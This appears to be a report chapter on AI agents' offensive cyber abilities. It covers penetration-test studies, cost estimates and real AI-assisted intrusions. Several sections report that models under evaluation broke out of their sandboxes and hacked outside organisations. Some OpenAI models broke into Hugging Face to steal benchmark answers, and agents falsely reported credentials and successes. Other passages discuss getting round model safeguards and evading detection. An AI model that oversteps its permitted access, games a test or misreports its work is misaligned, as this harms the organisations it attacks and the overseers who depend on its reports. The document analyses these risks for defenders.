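The timings give a rough idea of how fast such a team would need to be. The Opus defender on the military range took 48 minutes to detect and block its attacker. A team that reliably worked at that speed would have many chances to stop a 15-hour intrusion, even if GPT-6.2 Astra evaded it half the time. But the median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for 14 days, long enough for Astra to finish a typical run on Zero Energy about 20 times.

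## Authorised tests and accidental break-ins on live networks

Live networks have real users and accumulated clutter that test ranges lack. Both can help an intruder or waste an agent's time. Some organisations have let AI agents attack their own systems. In 2026, models from several AI companies also broke into real organisations by accident while being tested.

### A university network of about 8,000 machines

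*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professional penetration testers with several AI agents on the computer science networks of a large research university. Each participant started with an ordinary student's account, and the comparison covered up to ten hours of work each. The researchers built one agent framework, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a checking step tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

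The test included two versions of ARTEMIS, each of which submitted 11 findings. The version that combined models from several companies had 9 valid findings and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The version that ran only on GPT-5 had 6 valid findings and came seventh.

The scoring gave extra credit for technically difficult findings, although penetration testers normally look for easy ones first. But the better version of ARTEMIS would still have come second if findings had been scored on severity alone, behind a different person.

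The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the $60 for a professional. Lin and colleagues compare that $60 with the $18 an hour for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. Over ten hours, the second-placed version cost about $66 per valid finding and the GPT-5 version about $30, but a user of the GPT-5 version would also have had to weed out five false reports.

The professionals made far fewer false reports, with only two wrong among their 71 findings. In one of its mistakes, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed.

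ARTEMIS had trouble with anything that needed a screen. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS found the page but reported only minor faults in it. Working without a screen did help it once. Six professionals found a flaw in a server's management page, but none found the same flaw on an older server because their browsers would not load its page. ARTEMIS does not need a browser, and both versions of it got into the older server. Old equipment like this accumulates on live networks, and people may leave it alone simply because it is annoying to use.

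The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. Its earlier failures therefore came mostly from not noticing the flaws, rather than from lacking the skill to exploit them. It also tended to report a finding and move on, while the best professionals used what they had found to get further into the network. Moving on matters little in a search for flaws, but it would be a serious handicap in an intrusion.

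The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study cannot show how ARTEMIS would perform against active defence. The network was also unevenly hardened. The university required monthly vulnerability scans, patching deadlines, and endpoint detection on its more sensitive machines, yet each of the ten professionals found at least one flaw that gave them control of a system or administrator rights.

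The result is therefore better evidence about how ARTEMIS compares with people than about well-defended targets. It is also old, because ARTEMIS relied heavily on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are several generations behind the models that took over Zero Energy.

### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

AISI's two-week exercise, in which basic monitoring missed the agents completely, had a better-defended target. The staff attacked a copy of the platform, without real users or data, so this was not quite a live network. But the weaknesses they found also applied to the real platform.

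The simulated attacker had the same access as an ordinary AISI researcher. One model found a five-step route that let it reach other researchers' data, at a computing cost of less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since closed the route.

Few organisations know more than AISI about how AI agents attack networks. Unlike Zero Energy, the research platform was in everyday use, yet its staff didn't know about this route, so Harrow Pumps would be unlikely to know about a similar one in its own network.

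The staff also compared ways of using the models. Asking a model to review the platform's source code was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or described something that another part of the system already prevented. Experienced engineers had to sort the reports, so this method took more human time than any other. Letting an agent attack the running system took more preparation but gave clearer results, including the five-step route. An intruder without the source code has to work this way, and so avoids most of the sorting.

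AISI says every model it used found something worth fixing. It also worked with the UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre on a similar case study.

### Accidental break-ins through basic weaknesses

In both of those tests, the owners had agreed to the attack, but the organisations that AI models broke into by accident had not, and nobody had warned their security staff. The models were supposed to stay inside sealed test environments, but OpenAI's models broke out of theirs, and a fault in tests run by Irregular gave the others internet access.

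Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, and Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, describe break-ins at seven organisations during Irregular's tests:

| Model | Organisation | What let the model in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company that shared its name with the fictional target | Basic weaknesses |
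| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company | Leaked credentials |
| An Anthropic research model | A company with an exposed web application | Exposed credentials and a well-known kind of web flaw |
| Gemini | Three companies | A guessed password in one case, credentials in a public repository in two |
| Meta's Muse Spark | An outside service | An unspecified security flaw |

At least six of the seven had neglected a basic security precaution. Anthropic says its models used simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and "did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities". In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The company has not yet studied that incident as closely as the other three.

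*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributes the cases at Google, Anthropic and Meta, and some at OpenAI, to a single issue on its side. The Hugging Face break-in was separate. Constantin argues that one misconfigured test environment is a problem of managing suppliers, whereas four laboratories independently losing control of their models would be evidence of what the models can do. That is a fair point about how the models got online, but it does not explain how they then got into seven organisations, each with its own passwords and software.

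The damage varied widely. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Gemini entered three companies' systems but took nothing, apparently because it detected that it was in the wrong systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

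The Mythos 5 case poses the biggest challenge to the idea that good security staff are enough. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. Although the company handles malware every day, it made much the same mistake as Harrow did with its backup password.

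Such models can exploit more than basic weaknesses. Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, could already write exploits for the engine inside Chrome. A model that finds a working password doesn't need to do anything so difficult, so the break-ins mainly show which weaknesses the victims had left unfixed.

They also show only the successes. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets before finding one it could break into. A company that had fixed its basic weaknesses might well have been among the thousands the model passed over. The scan is weak evidence of how such a company would fare against an attacker who specifically targeted it.

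Opus 4.7's victim is more informative in that respect, because the model targeted it for its name and not because it looked weak. All four runs that Anthropic describes got in. But one company picked by coincidence is a tiny sample, and nothing suggests it was especially well defended.

By the time Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of those incidents dated from April, and Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The AI companies were also slow to learn of the break-ins. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case, and it didn't find the January incident until August. Gemini's break-ins happened in May, and Sabin reports that Irregular told the laboratories concerned in late July.

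PyPI's automated security systems reacted much faster, removing Mythos 5's package within about an hour, but the 15 systems had already installed it by then.

### The exception at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on the ExploitGym benchmark, with their cyber safeguards reduced. The models guessed that Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might hold the benchmark's solutions, and they broke in to steal them.

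In this case, the intruder got in by a new method. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset-processing software, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) says that its models used stolen credentials and zero-days, and that the case shows models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code.

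A previously unknown flaw in one company's own software may be easier to find than one in a browser that thousands of researchers have examined. Hugging Face also has to accept files from strangers, which gives an attacker far more opportunities than Harrow's gateway would. Still, finding the flaws, exploiting them and using the access is a complete intrusion, and no person directed it.

Even these models used basic weaknesses where they could. OpenAI found that during the incident they had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They relayed their traffic through one account and stored data in another. The Hugging Face case is an exception because it involved new flaws, but it also involved the kind of carelessness that let models into the other organisations.

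The result is surprising because Sol never managed to take over Zero Energy in AISI's tests. Sol had a stronger partner at Hugging Face, which may fully explain the difference. The tasks also differed. A model had to take over the network on Zero Energy, but it only had to reach certain files at Hugging Face. A network can be strong enough to prevent a takeover and still fail to protect those files, which are all that a thief after research designs would need.

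Hugging Face was actively defended, unlike most of the other victims as far as anyone can tell. It used language models to sort its security alerts, and this system eventually connected the signals and raised the alarm. But SANS, a security training organisation, writes that each of the first probes was too minor for anyone to have escalated it.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its account as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The earliest were on other organisations' systems. The models spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face itself, according to the company's account as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The activity ended after the security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical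 timeline of the intrusion*.

The defenders stopped the intrusion from going further, but only after the models had accessed five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with the benchmark's challenges and solutions, so they seem to have contained what the models were looking for. Hugging Face found no other access to customer content and no tampering with its public models or datasets.

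The weekend may have slowed the response, while an automated attacker could keep working through it. Hugging Face's later improvements included a system that alerts a responder within minutes to any serious signal, "any day of the week", which suggests that the old arrangements were slower, at least on some days.

AI helped the defenders both detect the attack and understand it. They used AI agents to analyse the intruder's log in hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but these refused to process the attack code because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

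### How much the victims' defences were worth

Before reaching Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had also gained higher privileges and moved between machines in OpenAI's own research environment. The company says its security team discovered the unusual activity. But Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI identified the initial exploit on 19 July, six days after the activity at Hugging Face had ended. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

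Models have now found routes that staff had not known about in three fairly capable technical organisations (AISI, Hugging Face and OpenAI). These cases are much stronger evidence about mature organisations than those of six companies with weak or exposed credentials. They also support the Zero Energy result, because these networks had developed around real work rather than being built as tests.

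But the models had a useful starting position in all three cases. AISI gave its agents a researcher's access, OpenAI's models were already running on its machines, and Hugging Face processes datasets that outsiders upload. A bank that accepts few files from strangers and gives outsiders no accounts would be harder to enter, but that would matter much less once an intruder had an employee's login.

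Hugging Face's two and a half days is quick compared with Mandiant's cases, but it would still have been too slow against the newest models. An attack using GPT-6.2 Astra that began on a Friday evening and ran at the model's median pace on Zero Energy would be finished by Saturday morning.

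## Which capabilities attackers can get, and at what cost

Very few people could launch that weekend attack today. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, and OpenAI does not sell that version to the public. An attacker can instead use a public model and put up with its refusals, join a programme for vetted defenders, steal or illegally buy access, or download a model that its maker no longer controls.

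### Public models and versions for vetted defenders

OpenAI has measured how often its models comply with requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios) reports the results for three versions of one model generation. Daybreak is OpenAI's access programme for defenders.

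| Version | Intended users | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Approved defenders who need to test exploits | 95% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters that OpenAI puts around Sol, but Sol still refused almost everything. Most of the refusals in this test therefore seem to come from the model's own training, and an attacker who got past only the filters would gain little.

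Sol could still be useful to an intruder, because much of an intrusion looks like ordinary IT work. At Harrow Pumps, the intruder had to read a script, log in to some servers with the password it contained, and copy files. An administrator might ask for help with any of these tasks, so a model that won't build an exploit chain may still do them.

Safeguards matter more for writing exploits. Anthropic reports that its public models can also turn security patches into working exploits when their safeguards are off, though fewer than Mythos Preview can. The safeguards are the main thing preventing people from using public models this way.

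OpenAI wants trusted defenders to have the strongest tools before attackers use comparable ones at scale, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The company lets firms such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into their own products. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes six months of subsidised access for organisations that often have no security budget.

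In testimony to the US Congress, Chris Meserole warned that AI's hacking abilities are a particular threat to small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A wider programme also means more accounts to steal, some at organisations that protect passwords poorly. A thief who took over an account with Daybreak Red access would go from a model that answers 1.5% of advanced requests to one that answers 95%. OpenAI could close the account once it noticed the misuse, so the thief might not have it for long.

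### Resold access and copied abilities

The illegal resellers described in the NCSC's November post, which Martin reported on, sell access to a model's API, the interface other software uses to send it requests. The buyer stays anonymous and may pay less, but the requests still go to the AI company's servers and are subject to whatever safeguards apply to the original account. So resold access to an ordinary account doesn't give a criminal the model that AISI tested.

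Distillation is a slower route, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. Meserole warns that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, which state-linked hackers could then exploit against the United States, and that developers could publish the copies for anyone to use. His organisation's members have a commercial reason to want distillation stopped, but that doesn't make the danger less real.

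### How far open-weight models trail

A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer can't monitor those copies, ban a user or withdraw the model, and users can often remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On cyber ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

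Other estimates of the lag are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI, on which Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 leads the open models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months, from a study by Lyptus Research. The lag in general ability may be shorter. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models.

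AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Early results suggested they might not. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, that month. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the network in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench it never managed to run its own code, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

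The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, whereas Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards on. That is a fair way to compare ability, but with their safeguards on, the American models usually refuse to help attackers, so Kimi K3 may be more useful to an attacker even though it is weaker.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. These are the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

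| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It is probably harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because the model never learned the missing material. But an attacker who can try several flaws, or the same one several times, would hardly notice the difference. One company's restraint also achieves little while a rival publishes a model that is just as good, and DeepSeek's model, which is also open to download, scored higher.

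By December, open-weight models had clearly caught up with the spring's closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small corporate network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also finished a harder version once, while Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be luck, but Kimi is evidently not far behind. Kimi refused no requests, and AISI did not have to modify it.

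Mythos 5 came out in June, so an open-weight model took about five months to match it. As AISI concludes, the gap has stayed broadly the same while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

Neither model took over Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra did. Astra came out in early September, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. Martin quotes an NCSC forecast that the capabilities of today's closed frontier models will probably be available in open-weight models in 2027.

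Attackers could take longer to get the abilities that matter most on a hardened network. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that open models lack the reliability to keep a long operation going and recover from setbacks more than they lack basic security knowledge. Zero Energy tests this reliability.

### How much AI helps unskilled attackers

An attacker with a capable model may not know how to use it. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Both groups attempted three complete attack chains,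 which involved attacking networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed the chains. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with a technical background, but the study's estimates were generally not statistically significant. The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because dividing 157 people by skill and access to AI leaves only a few dozen in each group.

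The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them basic skills, or just the motivation to carry on, more than it helped them with every step. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this difference was not significant either. Half of the people with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, so the safeguards slowed them down.

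These results are already out of date. The participants had to understand a model's advice and act on it, so their own skill limited what they could achieve, whereas an agent carries out the steps itself. In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared agents with human participants. They concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made offensive skills much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise.

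### What $10,000 buys

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 in computing. At that price, $10,000 buys about 59 attempts. If an attacker could get a model this good without safeguards, and each attempt independently had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁹.

| Chance per attempt | Expected successes | At least one success | Computing cost per success |
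|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (hardened target) | 0.6 | 45% | $16,800 |
| 5% | 3 | 95% | $3,360 |
| 20% (soft target) | 12 | over 99.9% | $840 |

A criminal with no particular target in mind gets more for the money by attacking poorly defended organisations. A hardened company would have to be worth 20 times as much to be an equally good target, so hardening protects it by making others more attractive. But $16,800 is very little for a government that wants one company's research, or for a gang that expects a large ransom.

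The 45% also depends on what the 1% means. Every attempt on every hardened network might have a 1% chance of success, or one hardened network in a hundred might have a weakness that the model always finds, while the other 99 have none that it can find. In the second case, attacking 59 different networks once each still gives a 45% chance of at least one success, but attacking one chosen network 59 times gives only a 1% chance.

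Retrying probably helps against some targets but not others. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed against a server and broke into it on another attempt. On Zero Energy, though, Sol always failed and the Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, which suggests that for some networks a model either can break in or can't, however often it tries. If so, cheap retries help a gang that would settle for any hardened company more than a spy who specifically wants Harrow's designs.

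The $168 figure may not apply to other networks. It is a median, and a few long runs could make the average higher. Every run behind it succeeded, but a failing agent might continue until its budget ran out. A larger network would take longer to search. On an actively defended network, the attacker might also have to replace lost footholds, stolen passwords and the machines used to launch the attack, and the computing bill doesn't include those costs.

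Attackers will also pay different prices for different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42 each, but seven in ten attempts on Doing Life failed. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each success cost $140 in total. A low price doesn't help if the model isn't good enough and every run gets stuck in the same place. In AISI's July tests, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $10,000 could run DeepSeek's model more than 8,000 times, but on average it got less far than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

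Attackers may do better against a difficult target by paying for longer runs. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person 10.5 hours when it had ten million tokens, up from 3.1 hours with two million. An attacker can therefore partly make up for an older model by spending more.

Rising computing bills could hurt defenders more than attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that defenders may not be able to afford the best AI for everything they protect, while an attacker pays only for the part they choose to attack. This argument is weaker for Harrow, which could afford to attack its own small network every week at $168 a run, than for an organisation with thousands of systems.

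### Can attackers automate vulnerability research?

Attackers can probably already automate turning a published fix into a working exploit. A fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, but writing the exploit used to require scarce expertise. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview did similar work on 8 of 18 Firefox patches and, without the source code, wrote full attacks for 8 of 21 Windows kernel patches.

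Attackers' ability to find unknown flaws is harder to judge. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical. Z.ai counted these flaws itself, and models tend to exaggerate severity. But if Z.ai used the models it publishes, an attacker could run the same search. The attacker would not have Z.ai's staff to sort the results, but attackers need less sorting than defenders do.

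Attackers with some money and skill can probably automate vulnerability research on ordinary software now, but laboratories still have a lead on the hardest targets. There is no comparable evidence that an open-weight model can do what Astra did in OpenAI's browser test, and the best open-weight model AISI has tested could not take over Zero Energy.

That lead could last longer if developers held back their strongest open models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights because of the cyber risk. Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs in place. A delay of a few months matters when the lead is only 4 to 7 months, but it works only if every leading developer does the same. Otherwise, attackers will probably be able to download something like GPT-6 Astra during 2027, and how much it helps them will depend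 partly on how many flaws defenders have fixed by then.

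## What real attackers have done with AI

Since September 2025, spies and criminals have used AI agents built on models less capable than GPT-6 Astra for large parts of real intrusions. They have nearly always got in through familiar kinds of weakness. Four facts about each case help to show whether well-defended organisations are at risk: who reported it, how much the AI did alone, how the attackers got in, and how good the victims' defences were. The last is usually the hardest to establish, because victims rarely describe their own security.

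### Spies using Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is backed by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among roughly 30 targets. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

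Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a web flaw, writing an exploit, breaking in and exploring the systems behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The attackers kept the main decisions, including whether to use stolen credentials and what data to take. They had also built the agent framework, mostly by connecting Claude to standard open-source testing tools.

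Claude often exaggerated its results, claiming to have credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check what it reported, which Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* says slowed the campaign. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That was fair at the time, but the Astra models' unbroken run of successes on Zero Energy suggests the obstacle is much smaller now.

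Anthropic did not publish how well the victims had defended themselves. The victims included major technology companies and government agencies, which usually employ security teams, so this campaign is some of the best evidence that deliberate attackers can use AI to get into mature organisations. The evidence is limited because Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only a minority of the targets, skilled people supervised the work, and even a large company can have a neglected server.

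### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

Many companies use FortiGate firewalls as their gateway for remote logins. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker who got into more than 600 of these firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker was probably one person or a small group after money. Amazon's investigators could read the attacker's plans, source code and victims' details because the attacker had left them on an open server.

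AI played a smaller part here than in the spying campaign. The attacker used at least two commercial models to plan attacks, write tools and suggest commands, but carried out the attacks with ordinary hacking software. In one case, the attacker gave a model a full map of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach more systems.

The firewalls' administration pages were open to the internet, with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. AWS did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in FortiGate itself. These victims were weakly defended, at least at the gateway. In several organisations, the attacker went on to copy every credential in the domain.

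According to the notes, the attacker repeatedly failed to break into services that the victims had patched or closed off, and AWS says the attacker moved on to easier targets instead of persisting. But one of the organisations whose main systems are described in the notes as "well-protected" was already a confirmed victim. The attacker had got into the organisation even though patching stopped the attack from reaching those systems.

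AWS blames many of the failures on the attacker's lack of skill. The models' commands were technically accurate, but when a plan didn't fit the network, the attacker could not repair a failed exploit or think of another approach. Newer agents can do both, so an equally unskilled attacker with a better agent might break into patched systems that held out in February.

### The first zero-day exploit developed with AI

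The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Several criminal groups were planning to use it in a mass attack. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. It worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, so it posed little risk to an organisation that had kept its passwords safe.

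Google has "high confidence" that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it does not think the criminals used Gemini. The code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score, all typical of a language model. These features are better evidence that AI wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code.

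Google's argument that AI helped find the flaw is indirect. The developer had written an exception that contradicted the software's own login rule. Fuzzing would probably miss this kind of mistake because it doesn't cause a crash, but a model can detect the contradiction from the code. Nobody outside the criminal groups knows how much of the work the AI did alone.

Google worked with the software's maker to disrupt the plan, and says it may have prevented the exploit's use. There are no known victims whose defences could be assessed. Google also saw hackers linked to China and North Korea using models for vulnerability research. One North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploits for those flaws. This helps attackers exploit known flaws faster, and doesn't require them to discover new ones.

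### An intrusion in under ten hours

On 2 September 2026, Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack on a company's network. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* says the attacker used more than 50 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue and did in under ten hours what would normally take people about two weeks. SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network* reports that the attack got in through a public API, and that a person started it but AI agents then carried out every stage. The agents used no zero-days.

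Unit 42's account of the AI's role relies at least partly on what the attacker said while negotiating a ransom. An extortionist has a reason to exaggerate the threat, but the speed of the attack makes heavy automation plausible. *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the attacker also left the victim an 80-page audit of its security.

Cornelißen compared Unit 42's report with its first version and with MITRE's data, and found mistakes. Unit 42 first called the incident a ransomware attack, which would mean that the attacker had locked the victim's files, but corrected this to an intrusion a day later. Earlier, in late August, CyberScoop had reported that the attacker exploited 50 applications, which is different from using 50 techniques. A technique is a kind of action, and an attacker could use 50 of them against far fewer applications.

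This makes the case a poor basis for precise claims about what the agents achieved, though it doesn't cast doubt on the intrusion itself. The victim had several layers of security, and different agents attacked different layers, so it was probably better defended than Harrow Pumps. Even so, Cornelißen writes that the agents needed only known vulnerabilities.

Google's investigators saw similar speed in another case. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built an agent framework from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The framework compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed its own technical problems. The attacker had already broken in and set up the framework, so the six hours did not cover a complete attack by AI alone.

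### ARTEX and other ready-made frameworks

By the autumn, attackers could use a ready-made framework instead of building their own. ARTEX, an open-source system released in July for security testing, coordinates agents that use commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses. In November, the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed hackers were using it against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) quotes the FBI as saying that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access "in under three hours".

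ARTEX's author withdrew the AI hacking tool on 8 October, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that copies and a paid edition remain in use. One copy contained a backdoor, so criminals who ran it risked being hacked.

The best-known victim is the European Commission, which confirmed on 19 November that it had detected an attack on 22 October. The attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline to protect them, which may have caused some of the disruption. It found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand.

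A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools. An unnamed EU official identified ARTEX, telling POLITICO that the EU's own cybersecurity service had found it, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) reports that the official who confirmed the attack did not elaborate. Two of the four facts are therefore missing, how the attackers got in and how much the AI did.

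The Commission has security specialists, and it detected and responded to the attack, so it was closer to being actively defended than most of the other victims. But attackers had already breached it twice in 2026, once through Ivanti software and once through its cloud systems, so being an important institution doesn't mean its network was well hardened.

Another open-source framework, CyberStrikeAI, turned up on a server that its user had left exposed. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, found that the user had divided an entire attack among 44 agents, from reconnaissance to stealing data and writing a report. In a short period in October, the user ran them against at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) quotes TrendAI as saying only that these organisations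 "were subjected to validation activity", which means checking whether weaknesses were real. This does not establish that the agents broke into all 19, and it gives little information about the organisations' defences.

TrendAI found two other operations against Japan in which AI did less. In one, a person used a language model for planning and writing tools, got into a mapping server that still had its default password, and stole land and business records. In the other, an experienced hacker used AI only to develop tools and scripts, and attacked network devices through published flaws, careless settings and passwords left in files. TrendAI concluded that AI had let attackers do more work, but that the work still consisted of looking for poorly secured systems.

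Unit 42 published two more collections of cases in November. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers attackers using Cairn, an open-source agent framework. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that, in total, people ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and got access or data at ten. Semiconductor and defence organisations have good reasons to protect themselves, but that does not prove that these targets had done so.

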